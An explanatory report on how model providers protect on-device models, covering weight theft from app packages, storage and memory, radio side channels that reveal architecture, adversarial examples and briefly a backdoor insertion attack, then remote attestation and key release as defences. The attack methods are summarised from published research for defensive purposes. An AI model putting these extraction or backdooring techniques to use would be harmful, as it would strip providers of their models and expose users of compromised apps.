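# When a model provider cannot verify the edge device that runs its model

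## The provider, the device and what can go wrong

A company that offers a machine-learning model can keep it on its own servers and let people send questions over the internet, or it can copy the model onto a machine that somebody else owns, which is called on-device or edge deployment. The company that trained or owns the model and decides who may run it is the *model provider*. The machine that runs the copy is the *edge device*, which may be a phone, a camera, a server in a customer's building, or a microcontroller, the tiny processor inside a sensor or an appliance. Once the copy arrives, the provider no longer controls the hardware and software around its model, and it often has no reliable way to learn what they are.

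Companies accept this because local models have practical advantages. Personal data can stay on the device, and the device answers faster because it sends nothing over a network, as Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) note in *GuaranTEE*. The features also keep working without a reliable connection and add no server cost per call, benefits that Google lists for its own on-device models in *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. In healthcare and finance, the provider may have little choice because regulation typically limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks and defences by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026). However, the provider has to use smaller models and maintain them on many machines.

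Large companies now routinely ship proprietary models this way. Two of the five models in Apple's third generation, introduced in June 2026, run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, too many for a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps the full model in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the request. Apple also designs the chips and operating system that run these models. Google has less control over where its equivalent, Gemini Nano, runs. The model was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026 (McCullough, *Gemma 4*, 2026), and Google lists supported phones, tablets and laptops from more than a dozen brands.

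### An example: a 1.5 GB model on a phone

Most of a model file consists of *weights*, also called parameters. *Inference* means running the finished model on an input to get an output, mostly by multiplying numbers derived from the input by the weights, layer after layer. In ordinary inference the processor needs the weights unencrypted when it uses them, so encrypting the stored file protects them only until somebody runs the model.

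Suppose a provider ships a language model with 3 billion weights. It started from a *public backbone*, an openly available pretrained model, and *fine-tuned* it, meaning that it continued the model's training on its own data. The provider therefore owns the difference between its weights and the public ones. Google has a comparable arrangement. According to McCullough, Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, which Google offers under an open licence.

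To fit the model on a phone, the provider stores each weight in 4 bits, which allows 16 distinct values, where training commonly uses 16 bits. The arithmetic is short:

3,000,000,000 weights × 4 bits = 12,000,000,000 bits = 1,500,000,000 bytes, or about 1.5 GB.

At 16 bits per weight the same model would take 6 GB. The example is ordinary for 2026, when flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola can run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Some providers compress further. The abstract of Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* mentions 2-bit training for the company's on-device model, which also has about 3 billion parameters. However, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes the scheme as low-bit palettization, in which each weight is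 an index into a small table of shared values, rather than a uniform 2 bits.

The phones in the example reach their buyers through resellers, which is also common. Google sells its Pixel 11 phones both in its own store and through retail partners, according to its announcement, *The Pixel 11 series*. The provider in this example does not make the phones and never handles one.

### What a device configuration contains

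The provider tested its model on a few phones in its laboratory. A customer's phone may differ from those in its hardware, firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the chips), operating system, drivers, inference software (which loads the model), model file, and settings for each run. Together these make up the *device configuration*.

Configurations vary even when nobody interferes. Android devices use three different versions of Gemini Nano. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the desktop browser tests the speed of the graphics processor, then downloads either a larger variant of Gemini Nano, for instance with 4 billion parameters, or a smaller one with perhaps 2 billion. Chrome later swaps in new versions while it is running. App developers can also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, and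 the seed, which makes that randomness repeatable. Two devices that nobody has tampered with can therefore give different answers to the same question, so an unexpected answer is weak evidence of tampering.

Security engineers have several standard tools for detecting an unexpected configuration. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Engineers call a hash a *measurement* when they use it to compare software or data with a known good value. The provider could measure its 1.5 GB file before release and ask for the measurement of the copy on the phone. But a program on the phone has to do the measuring, and a malicious program can skip that step and return the expected value.

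A *digital signature* deals with part of this. The holder of a private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that message. The check is reliable only while the private key stays secret. A signature by itself also does not show when the message was signed, so an attacker can resend an old signed message.

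*Secure boot* checks signatures at start-up. Code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader checks the operating system before starting it. If a check fails, start-up stops. Some phones let their owners unlock the bootloader and install a different system. Google's interface for sending prompts to Gemini Nano does not support phones unlocked in this way, according to Google's *Get started with Prompt API*. Secure boot protects the phone, but by itself it gives a distant company no evidence of what software started.

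A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated by hardware, so that the rest of the device, including its operating system, cannot read or change its code and data. Most phones have a version called TrustZone, which the chip designer Arm introduced in 2004. It divides the machine into a secure world and a *normal world*. The normal world contains the main operating system, the apps and usually the graphics processor and the NPU, a chip for model arithmetic. Software in the secure world can read everything in the normal world, but software in the normal world cannot read the secure world's memory.

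Designers keep the secure world small because any line of its code could contain a mistake. The *trusted computing base* is the hardware and code that must be correct for a security claim to hold. Siby and colleagues cite one TrustZone system in which the trusted operating system and the secure monitor, the firmware that switches between worlds, total 210,000 lines of code. They also point out that the secure world has too little memory for an entire large model, so a 1.5 GB file is ordinarily stored and run in the normal world. The phone's owner and the provider have different interests there. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running AI agents on phones, assumes that users trust the normal world on their own devices but model providers do not.

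### Who takes part and who might interfere

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a system for microcontrollers, distinguishes four roles: the provider, the device, the user of the result, and the *verifier*, which checks evidence from the device before anyone relies on the result. One party can hold more than one role.

Age checks show how these roles are divided in practice. In July 2026 Incode, an identity-verification company, released a model that estimates a person's age from a selfie on that person's own device, and the chat platform Discord began testing it (Salivio, 2026, *Incode launches on-device age checks for platforms*). Incode is the provider, the phone is the edge device, and Discord is the user of the result. Incode's server is the verifier. It analyses metadata for signs of altered results and of injection, which means feeding the software a prepared image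 in place of the live camera picture, according to Biometric Update's *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device*. The server cannot repeat the calculation because the picture of the face never leaves the phone. The person holding the phone has none of the four roles but may well want a wrong answer, for example if they are fifteen.

The owner is the most obvious person who might interfere with an edge device, and has the most time to do it. An owner can install software, search the storage and in some cases replace the operating system. Sometimes this takes no skill. In May 2026 a reporter looked for the Gemini Nano file on a Mac and found it in a folder that macOS normally hides, according to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. The file was named "weights.bin" and was more than 4 GB. Developers often leave models unencrypted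 on devices, according to *Amulet* (2025), which describes a system for protecting them. Most owners have no interest in the weights, though, and some replace the operating system for reasons unrelated to the model.

A malware author controls software on the phone remotely, possibly on thousands of phones at once, but cannot open the case. The owner is also a victim and would gladly help the provider find the problem. A reseller has the phone before the buyer does and could install altered software that the buyer takes for the original. Secure boot with a locked bootloader makes a replaced operating system hard to hide, but it does nothing about an extra app that the reseller installs.

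A rival company needs to buy only one phone to copy the model, because every phone in the example carries the same file. In a laboratory, its engineers can read the flash chip directly or record timing and electrical emissions while the model runs. Tsiatsikas and colleagues observe that anyone with physical access or privileged software access can copy the complete model from a device's storage, and that hardware attacks bypass software protections. Attackers who unpack a model on one device can also use what they learn to attack other devices that share the model, even without opening them. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) addresses this threat.

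### What an attacker may want

An attacker's simplest aim is to obtain the model. The attacker may want the weights themselves, or only the model type and structure, which help in building a copy. The provider cannot undo this loss, because the attacker keeps the old version even if the provider releases a new one.

Another attacker wants somebody to accept a false result, which requires neither stealing the model nor changing it. A teenager facing an age check doesn't need Incode's weights; a short program that sends "pass" to the server would be enough if the server accepted it. The scale of the harm also differs. Extracting the weights from one phone exposes them for every phone, whereas forging a result on one phone produces only one false result, unless the method is easy to repeat.

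The third aim is to alter the model and leave it running. The attacker might remove a restriction or install a *backdoor*, a change that makes the model behave normally on ordinary inputs but respond to a particular trigger in a way the attacker chose. The phone's owner is often the person harmed. Siby and colleagues give the examples of banking and medical services, where a leaked or modified model could expose personal information or lead to identity theft.

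A defence against one of these aims can be useless against another. Even perfect secrecy for the weights does not ensure that the device runs the model, and a rival can still read a file that has been verified as unchanged. Research has concentrated on theft. Of the 61 studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, 17 describe attacks and 44 describe defences. Roughly a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers concern intellectual property, while only two attack papers deal with tampering or corrupted results. These counts come from a keyword search of peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025, so they reflect researchers' interests and are weak evidence of how often each attack happens.

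### What the provider knows without any checks

Suppose the provider in the example does no checking. Its download server receives a request for the model that includes the name of a phone, an operating system version and perhaps a customer account. The server sends the file, even though the name and version are plain text that any program can write.

The provider now knows which bytes it sent, when, and to which account and network address. It does not know whether a phone made the request, because an emulator, software that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer, can send the same one. If there is a phone, the provider cannot tell whether it runs the manufacturer's operating system, whether another program is reading its memory, or whether the model file still matches the one released. When a result comes back, the provider knows only that it came from something able to use the account.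 The usual way to get better evidence is *remote attestation*, a protocol in which a device sends signed measurements of its software to a distant verifier.

Controls that run on the device do not fill this gap. Android's system service for Gemini Nano limits how many requests each app may make, and Chrome deletes its copy of the model when disk space runs low. These controls work only while the software that enforces them is intact, and deletion removes only the copy which that software manages, not a second copy on a memory stick.

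With a cloud service, the provider chooses and repairs the machines, keeps the weights on them, and counts the queries. It can close an account or replace the model for everyone within hours. Users see only the model's answers, and although a determined user can collect enough of them to train an imitation, which is called *model extraction*, every question has to go through the provider's server. If the model runs on a phone, the same user can question it offline for as long as they like, or copy the model file.

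## How weights and model type leak from a device

An attacker could read a model on a phone from several places. The model arrives inside an app package or as a separate download. The phone keeps it in storage, an app loads it into memory, and the processor or an accelerator (a GPU or NPU) reads it from there. Protecting the model in one of these places often doesn't protect it in the next, and the attacker needs access to only one.

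### In the app package

An Android app comes as one compressed file, which anyone can download from an app store and unpack with free tools. If the developer left the model unencrypted, an attacker can get the weights this way without access to a phone. The model file is rarely hard to find because frameworks, the software libraries that run models, use standard file extensions, such as .tflite for Google's LiteRT and .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML.

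To measure how many developers leave models open in this way, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. Their program unpacked each app, searched it for machine-learning libraries, and picked out likely model files by ending, folder name and size. It then had to decide whether each file was encrypted. For that it calculated the file's entropy, which measures how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

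H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i. Encryption makes all the values about equally common, so each pᵢ is close to 1/256 and H is close to 8, its maximum. Most unencrypted model files in one of the stores scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which can also score high.

"Mind Your Weight(s)", a study of mobile apps, found 1,468 apps with models on the device, and 602 of these (41%) did not encrypt them. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, against 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. One reason may be that many Chinese apps license face-recognition models from SenseTime, and encryption tools exist for SenseTime's software. The total of 1,468 is probably too low, since the study's detection program missed 30 of 219 machine-learning apps in a test.

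In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey paper), Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) later ran the same program on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. They obtained about 16,500 models, of which 48.81% were unencrypted. Many of the models were duplicates, and 33.83% of the roughly 3,000 distinct ones were unencrypted. The researchers report that this share rose over the period.

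The 41% and 49% figures don't show a trend, because the first is a share of apps and the second is a share of models. In the older study, 4,254 of 6,522 model files (65%) had no protection, although the paper prints 77%.

Nayan and colleagues suspect that developers skip encryption because most of the available tools work only with one vendor's products or one framework. Overhead does not explain these numbers, since the team decrypted a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds.

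No count of this size seems to have appeared for 2025 or 2026, and recent papers still cite the old ones. *NeuroDeX* (2025), which describes a tool for recovering models from compiled programs, repeats the 41% from five years earlier. The counts are also a poor guide to language models. The largest extracted model that Sun and colleagues list is 20 MB, whereas a phone often downloads a 1.5 GB model separately, so the model never appears in the package.

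### In storage

Android and iOS normally prevent apps from reading each other's private files. This protection depends on the operating system, which the phone's owner may be able to take control of. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for running language models in a phone's protected hardware, attributes the risk of storing weights on phones to *jailbreaking*, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions.

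On a desktop computer the owner often needs no such step. Google appears to accept this exposure for the Gemini Nano file that a reporter found on a Mac in May 2026. Its guide explains how Chrome downloads, updates and deletes the model but describes no measure to hide the file from the computer's owner. Each update is a complete new model, so the owner receives every version in full. An internal Chrome page also shows which version is installed.

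Some of the browser's functions, such as its proofreader, need an additional download of *LoRA* weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It stores the change to a weight matrix W as the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B, so the model calculates with W + AB. If W is 2,000 × 2,000, it holds 4,000,000 numbers, while a 2,000 × 8 matrix A and an 8 × 2,000 matrix B hold only 32,000 in total. This saves disk space, but the weights the provider trained for a particular task arrive separately from the rest, so an attacker does not have to work out which ones they are.

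Google can probably accept the risk of leaked weights. Its larger Gemini models stay on its own servers, it already gives away the related Gemma models, and Chrome has to run on computers that Google did not build. A small company whose only product is a fine-tuned model has more to lose from a leak.

### In memory, after decryption

To run an encrypted model, an app decrypts the weights into a region of memory called a buffer. The app eventually releases the buffer so that other data can use the space, but releasing it doesn't erase the weights.

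Sun and colleagues used this to test the apps that did encrypt, running them on their own phones with Frida, a free tool that inserts code into a running program. Whenever an app was about to release a large buffer, the inserted code first copied its contents. They recognised models in these copies by typical words such as "conv1", a common layer name, or by a buffer size that matched the encrypted file.

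They selected 82 apps this way and got the machine-learning feature to run in only 29, partly because many of the others required a local bank account or a phone number from a certain region. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, although the paper gives 66% and later papers have copied the error. Developers often license the same models, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps. Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package, but the researchers still found the readable models in memory.

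Nayan and colleagues repeated the attack on 10 encrypted models and recovered none. Some apps blocked the inserted code or never ran their models, and others asked for phone numbers and bank accounts. The program also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. These obstacles hinder researchers working through a random sample in limited time, but a rival that wants one particular model can open a bank account and spend a month on it. The failure is therefore weak evidence that encryption works. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI, also say that theft is far from trivial because unusual encryption and home-made frameworks make models hard to recover.

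An attacker can avoid that difficulty by running the model without reading its weights. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that searches an app for the functions that load and run its model, then calls them in the right order with inputs of the attacker's choice. The app itself decrypts the model file and prepares the input, and the tool bypasses any licence check. The tool got meaningful results from 1,250 (83%) of 1,511 apps with on-device models, which were among the most-installed on Google Play as of September 2021. It worked on 88% of the 821 apps in the sample that stored their models in custom formats that ordinary tools cannot interpret.

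The attackers gained free and unlimited use of the models, which they could run on a server and offer to others, but this does not mean that 83% of the apps lost their weights. For a provider that charges by the device, the damage may be similar.

All of these attacks took place on phones that the attackers owned. Stealing a model from somebody else's phone usually requires control of the operating system, so someone who only wants the weights would find it easier to buy a phone. Android is built on the Linux kernel, which has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 publicly reported flaws, according to *FlexServe* (2026), which describes a system for running language models securely on phones. An attacker who exploits one of these flaws could read weights and user data while the model runs, but most of them do not give that much control, and manufacturers have repaired many.

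### On the way to the accelerator

Sun and colleagues found 1,468 apps with on-device models, and 797 of them used the GPU. In a desktop computer or an on-site server, the GPU often sits on a separate card, and the weights travel to it over a connection called PCIe. Nayan and colleagues describe an attack named Hermes that records this traffic and rebuilds the entire model with the same weights as the original. The attacker needs access to the machine's hardware, and the recording device's memory limits how much it can capture.

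A phone normally has no such connection to tap, because its GPU and main processor share the same memory. But the software that manages this memory runs in the normal world, so an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to read the weights from it.

### How attackers identify the model type

A provider that hides its weights may still reveal the *model type*, meaning the architecture (the number, kinds and sizes of the layers) and the public backbone, if the model has one.

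Model files often contain the architecture in readable form. Common formats list the layers in order, with names such as "conv1" and "relu" and the dimensions of each. Some developers remove the names, or compile the model into ordinary program code so that no separate model file remains. This slows attackers, but researchers have built tools that reverse it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe one, REDLC, that recovered 18 common models from compiled programs with 99% accuracy.

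To find the backbone, an attacker compares the model with public ones. Companies that fine-tune a model often leave many of its layers unchanged, so the weights in those layers match the original exactly. Even when every weight has changed slightly, the dimensions and general pattern remain. Huang and colleagues describe early work that matched models from Android apps to pretrained models on TensorFlow Hub, a public library, by comparing structure and parameters. The backbone of the 3-billion-weight language model in the earlier example would be easy to identify in the same way, because only a few public models will have the same number of layers, layer width and vocabulary size.

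Attackers can also learn a model's architecture without reading any file, through a *side channel*, a physical or timing effect that reveals what a chip is doing. For instance, a large layer takes longer to run than a small one. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report an attack on a mobile GPU that identified architectures from the running times of individual operations. It was correct every time when the software used fixed optimisation settings, and 97.2% of the time when developers had disguised the operations' names.

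### Listening to a GPU through a wall

Side channels can also work at a distance. ModelSpy, an attack that Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, reconstructs a model's architecture from the radio waves that a GPU gives off.

The components of a graphics card emit a steady signal. When the GPU runs a model, it reads from and writes to its memory in a pattern that depends on the layers, and this activity makes the signal stronger and weaker, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave to transmit sound. The researchers write the received signal as

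s(t) = carrier(t) × activity(t)

where the activity term contains the information about the model. Their receiver, an antenna and a small software-controlled radio, fits in a backpack.

They trained a neural network to translate the signal back into a list of layers. Recording thousands of models by antenna would have taken a long time, so they trained it first on logs of memory activity from 2,300 architectures, which software can collect automatically, and then on radio recordings of another 260. They tested it on 260 architectures not used in training, using five NVIDIA desktop cards. It identified the correct layer type for 97.6% of the moments in the recordings and correctly estimated 94.0% of the layer settings, such as filter size.

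The 97.6% is a share of moments in time, so long layers count for more than short ones, and the short ones were harder to recognise. A stricter measure is the number of layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the reconstructed list into the true one, divided by the length of the true list. This averaged 0.14, or about 14 corrections per 100 layers, and was 0.20 for the very deep network ResNet-101. The best earlier method for unseen architectures, designed for a probe millimetres from the card and adapted to this task, scored 0.49.

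The share of moments classified correctly was still 86.7% at five metres but fell to 42.3% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. Training on one generation of graphics cards and testing on another reduced the share to 70.5% on average, so an attacker does best by training on the same card as the target.

None of the tests involved a phone. The attack is most relevant to a provider whose model runs on a GPU server in a customer's building, where a visitor in the next room might learn the architecture without logging in. The owner of an ordinary phone has easier ways to learn it. The researchers also recorded signals from Llama and other language models. The repeating layers are visible in those signals, but the researchers did not measure how well the reconstruction works on these models. ModelSpy does not recover weights. Recovering them from emissions is much harder on a GPU,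 because it processes many numbers at once and their signals overlap.

### Why the type matters when the weights are hidden

The type of a model helps an attacker to fool it. An *adversarial example* is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong answer. In the *fast gradient sign method*, which Xiao and colleagues used, the attacker calculates how the model's error would change if each pixel of an image became slightly brighter or darker. Every pixel then moves a small step in the direction that increases the error:

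x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the model's error, ∇ₓL lists how fast L changes with each pixel, and ε is the size of the step. The calculation requires the weights. Without them, the attacker trains a *surrogate model*, a copy that performs about as well as the original. The attacker uses the surrogate to calculate the changes to the image, then tries the altered image on the real model. This works better the more similar the two models are.

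In the ModelSpy experiments, reconstructing a hidden model's architecture made adversarial images more effective against it. One hidden model was a vision transformer, a type of image model that works on patches of a picture. Adversarial images made with an unrelated network, ResNet-34, fooled it 13% of the time, compared with 59% for images made with a surrogate built from the reconstructed architecture. Averaged over the five hidden models on the same set of images, the success rate rose from about 31% with a mixture of common architectures to 54% with the reconstructed ones.

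Knowing the public backbone can be even more useful, because its weights resemble the hidden ones. Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, which identifies the pretrained model behind an app and builds a close copy to craft attack inputs. It succeeded against 38 of 53 real Android apps.

Hiding the weights reduces the danger. Model formats for phones usually leave out what is needed to calculate ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, but a tool named REOM restores it. In REOM's tests, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, attacks succeeded 89% of the time with full access to the weights and 10% without it. An attacker who knows the architecture or the backbone succeeds at a rate somewhere between the two.

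Huang and colleagues doubt that such attacks are practical on phones, because the owner controls the camera and an outsider can't easily alter its input. This is a good argument when the owner is the victim, but it fails for an age or identity check, where the person holding the phone may want the wrong answer and can put anything in front of the camera.

Knowing the backbone also helps an attacker recover the weights. If the provider fine-tuned a public model, the attacker already has weights close to the secret ones and only has to find the difference. Some protections disguise the weights by rearranging or scaling them, but an attacker can partly undo this by matching the disguised weights to the public ones. An attacker who knows the architecture can also copy the model more effectively through queries. In a study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, information from a device's shared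 cache memory made model extraction up to 5.8 times as effective as extraction without it, and the most useful detail was the model's input image size.

### What a leak costs the provider

Sun and colleagues estimated how much a thief saves by stealing a model. They assumed a face-recognition model trained on 750,000 images by five engineers working for a year. Labelling the images costs at least $9,000, computing and storage $38,040, and salaries $725,000, for a total of $772,040. Salaries make up nearly all of this, so the estimate depends mostly on how many people the thief would otherwise have had to employ. *TZ-LLM* reports that language models can cost millions of dollars to develop. For a fine-tuned model, the loss is closer to the cost of the provider's own data and training, since anyone can download the backbone for free.

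Licence prices give a second estimate. Face++, a Chinese provider of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline on any number of devices. The provider cannot count devices under such a licence, so it has little chance of noticing an unpaid copy. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies' apps using the same licence, and one licence appeared in the apps of 12 companies. Some of this sharing may have been legitimate.

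A leak can also harm people who never dealt with the provider. In the same study, 59% of the apps with on-device models used liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. One liveness detection model was in 81 apps, including some from unrelated companies. Anyone who extracted it from the least protected app could develop ways to fool it and try them on the other 80. The provider can release a new model, which takes time to reach every app, or try to prove later that a copy is its own. *THEMIS*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, addresses the problem of proving ownership.

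Sun and colleagues warned 12 large vendors about their findings, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

Researchers have since proposed many ways to prevent these leaks, but they have paid less attention to defences against other attacks. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues lists 6 papers on adversarial attacks, more than on any other category of attack, and none on defending against them. This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the search covered only papers that mention on-device or edge models. Developers can train a model to resist adversarial examples before it reaches a phone, so the search would have missed much of that work. The gap for tampering is harder to dismiss, because the review lists only 3 defence papers on it, although DeepPayload, one of the attacks, inserted a hidden backdoor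 into the models of 54 out of 116 real Android apps without retraining them. Only 5 of the 44 defence papers cover language models, all from 2024 or 2025.

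## Checking a device before giving it the model

The provider in the example can encrypt its 1.5 GB file once and let anyone download it, because the file is useless without the key. The provider then has to decide which phones get the key. Remote attestation can help it decide by providing evidence that the phone's operating system cannot falsify.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general scheme and vocabulary for remote attestation. Engineers usually call it RFC 9334, its number in the document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is informational, so it defines roles and messages but no data format.

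In this vocabulary, the device is the *attester*, and the information it sends about itself is *evidence*. The *verifier* judges the evidence and produces an *attestation result*. The *relying party* uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to hand over a model. An *endorser*, normally the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware. One use Birkholz and colleagues list is protecting a machine-learning model from attackers, who may include the device's buyer. In that case, the manufacturer's service releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after the device passes the check.

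### From start-up to decision

Every check begins with a *root of trust*, a component that the verifier must trust because nothing beneath it can produce evidence about it. On a phone, this is usually code fixed in the chip and a signing key in the TEE. The endorser supplies a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to genuine hardware.

In *measured boot*, each stage of start-up hashes the next stage before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, which then hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system. Measured boot records each hash and continues even if the software is unapproved, whereas secure boot would stop. The verifier then decides whether the software is acceptable.

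A later stage must not be able to change what earlier stages recorded about it. Many computers have a separate security chip for this, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which keeps a running value R and updates it with each measurement m:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

H is a cryptographic hash, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Malicious software that starts late can add more measurements, but it can't remove its own measurement or set R to a value it chooses, because it can't find an input that hashes to a chosen value.

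The verifier then sends a *nonce*, a random number it has never used before, and the root of trust signs the measurements and the nonce together. This stops an attacker from reusing old evidence. Timestamps serve the same purpose if the device has a clock that the verifier trusts, but many TEEs have no clock of their own. A server can also send all the devices a new number at intervals, which they include in their evidence until the next one arrives. The verifier then doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each device.

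When the evidence comes back, the verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce, and compares the measurements with known good values, called *reference values*. Collecting these can take a lot of work. If the provider supports 12 phone makers with 10 models each, and every model gets a monthly update, it needs 12 × 10 × 12 = 1,440 reference values a year for the operating system alone, and a missing one locks out honest customers. A verifier can instead check who signed the operating system and how recent it is. This is easier to maintain, but the provider then accepts whatever the manufacturer signs.

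Finally, the verifier applies an *appraisal policy*, a set of rules that turns this information into a result, which need not be a plain yes or no. The provider writes the rules if it runs the verifier itself.

### The passport and the background check

The verifier's result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the *passport model*, the phone sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it shows to the relying party. The phone can keep the result and show it to several companies. In the *background-check model*, the phone gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

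A passport suits a small provider because the provider needs only the verifier's public key and doesn't have to handle the evidence, whose format differs between manufacturers. However, a result that the verifier signed in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. A background check gives a current answer but also reveals more about the phone to the provider. The provider can also run the verifier on its own server, as the rest of the example assumes.

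### Releasing the key to one phone

Android has a version of the scheme called *key attestation*. An app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a key pair, and the private key never leaves the hardware. The hardware returns a chain of certificates, one of which contains the evidence. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists the fields in this evidence, including the root of trust, the operating system version, the date of the latest security update, and the identity of the app that requested the key. According to A-SIT Plus, which develops software for checking this evidence, the root-of-trust field shows whether the bootloader is locked and which key approved the operating system. It also gives the boot state as verified, self-signed, unverified or failed.

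The provider's server sends a nonce, and the app includes it in a request for a new key pair. The app sends the key's certificates to the server. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns against checking them on the phone, because a compromised operating system could make the check succeed. The server confirms that each certificate signs the next, that the chain starts from one of Google's root certificates, and that no certificate is on Google's revocation list. It then checks that the nonce matches the one it sent and that the other fields meet its policy.

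If the phone passes, the server encrypts the 256-bit model key with the phone's new public key and sends it to the phone. Only the hardware that made the key pair can decrypt this message. The message is short, and the 1.5 GB file can come from any download site.

The table shows what the provider would learn in December 2026 from three phones of the same model.

| | Ordinary phone | Phone with a modified system | Phone with old firmware |
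|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | locked | unlocked | locked |
| Boot state | verified | unverified | verified |
| Approved by | manufacturer's key | no recognised key | manufacturer's key |
| Security update | November 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 |
| Decision | release the key | do not release the key | depends on the policy |

The owner of the second phone unlocked the bootloader and installed a different operating system. That system can display any version number on its settings screen, but it cannot change the lock state, which the secure hardware receives before the system starts. The November date is weak evidence because whoever built the system chose it. If the owner had signed the system with their own key and relocked the bootloader, the state would be "self-signed" and the provider's list would not include that key.

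The owner might pass the nonce to a friend's unmodified phone and return that phone's evidence to the server, which would then encrypt the model key for the friend's phone. To use the key there, the owner needs a cooperating app on that phone, but the unmodified operating system reports which app made the request. The server therefore blocks this attack if its policy accepts only the provider's own app, but not if the policy omits the app's identity.

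Nobody has tampered with the third phone, and all its software is genuine. But it lacks ten months of security updates, so malware may have taken control through a published flaw without changing anything that the phone measures at start-up. The evidence can't show whether this has happened. A reasonable policy would be to release the key if the last update is under three months old and otherwise ask the owner to update first. Owners of phones that no longer receive updates can't do this, so the provider has to decide how many of these customers it is willing to lose.

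Key release fixes the simplest leaks from the previous section, because the copies in the app package and in storage stay encrypted. It also makes extracting models from memory harder. Frida, the tool that Sun and colleagues used, normally needs either control of the operating system or a modified copy of the app, and both usually show up in the evidence. However, the weights are still unencrypted in the normal world while the model runs.

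Apple's equivalent gives the provider less information about the operating system. As Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* describes, the app holds a key bound to the Secure Enclave, Apple's protected processor. Apple attests the key once, and the app can then sign later requests with it. SwiftRocks' *App Attest*, a developer's guide, says it is unclear whether Apple checks for jailbreaking during this process. The provider can be fairly confident that a request comes from its own app on a real Apple device, but it should not assume that the device is unmodified.

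Microcontrollers can use a simpler arrangement. The provider, or the company that builds the product, installs a secret key in each device at the factory and keeps a matching key to check the device later. The verifier then doesn't need Google or any other endorser, but it has to keep a record for every device and protect any secret keys it holds.

Few developers use these checks. *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of how Android apps store keys, found 2,724 requests for attestation, covering 0.98% of the keys in its sample. An earlier scan of 112,886 apps, in January 2021, found 5 that used attestation. The first figure counts requests and the second counts apps, and neither sample is limited to apps that contain models. Even so, providers who check devices this way are probably a small minority.

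### What to do when a phone fails

Refusing an unverified phone protects the weights best, but it also turns away people with old or unusual phones, most of whom have no interest in stealing the model. The policy must also cover getting no answer, because the verifier may be offline. If the app releases the key when no answer arrives, an attacker can get the key by blocking the network connection.

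The provider can offer a weaker model instead. In the example, the obvious choice is the public backbone, since a leak of it would do the provider almost no harm, but users of that phone lose the benefit of the fine-tuning.

If the provider runs the model in the cloud, the phone's owner can use the full model and the weights stay on the provider's machines, but the privacy and cost advantages of running it locally are lost.

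A fourth choice is to release the key now and revoke access later. The server might issue a key for 30 days and require a new check before renewing it. This gives the owner of the phone with old firmware a month to install the update, but a thief keeps any weights already copied. A bank that accepts a forged device check one day can reject it the next and be safe again. A model provider may have lost the model by then, so it has reason to set a stricter policy than the bank.

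### What a pass doesn't show

A phone that passes the check may still run software with bugs. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", which in practice means that the software matches an approved version. An approved kernel still contains undiscovered flaws, and someone who finds one can take over a phone that passes every check.

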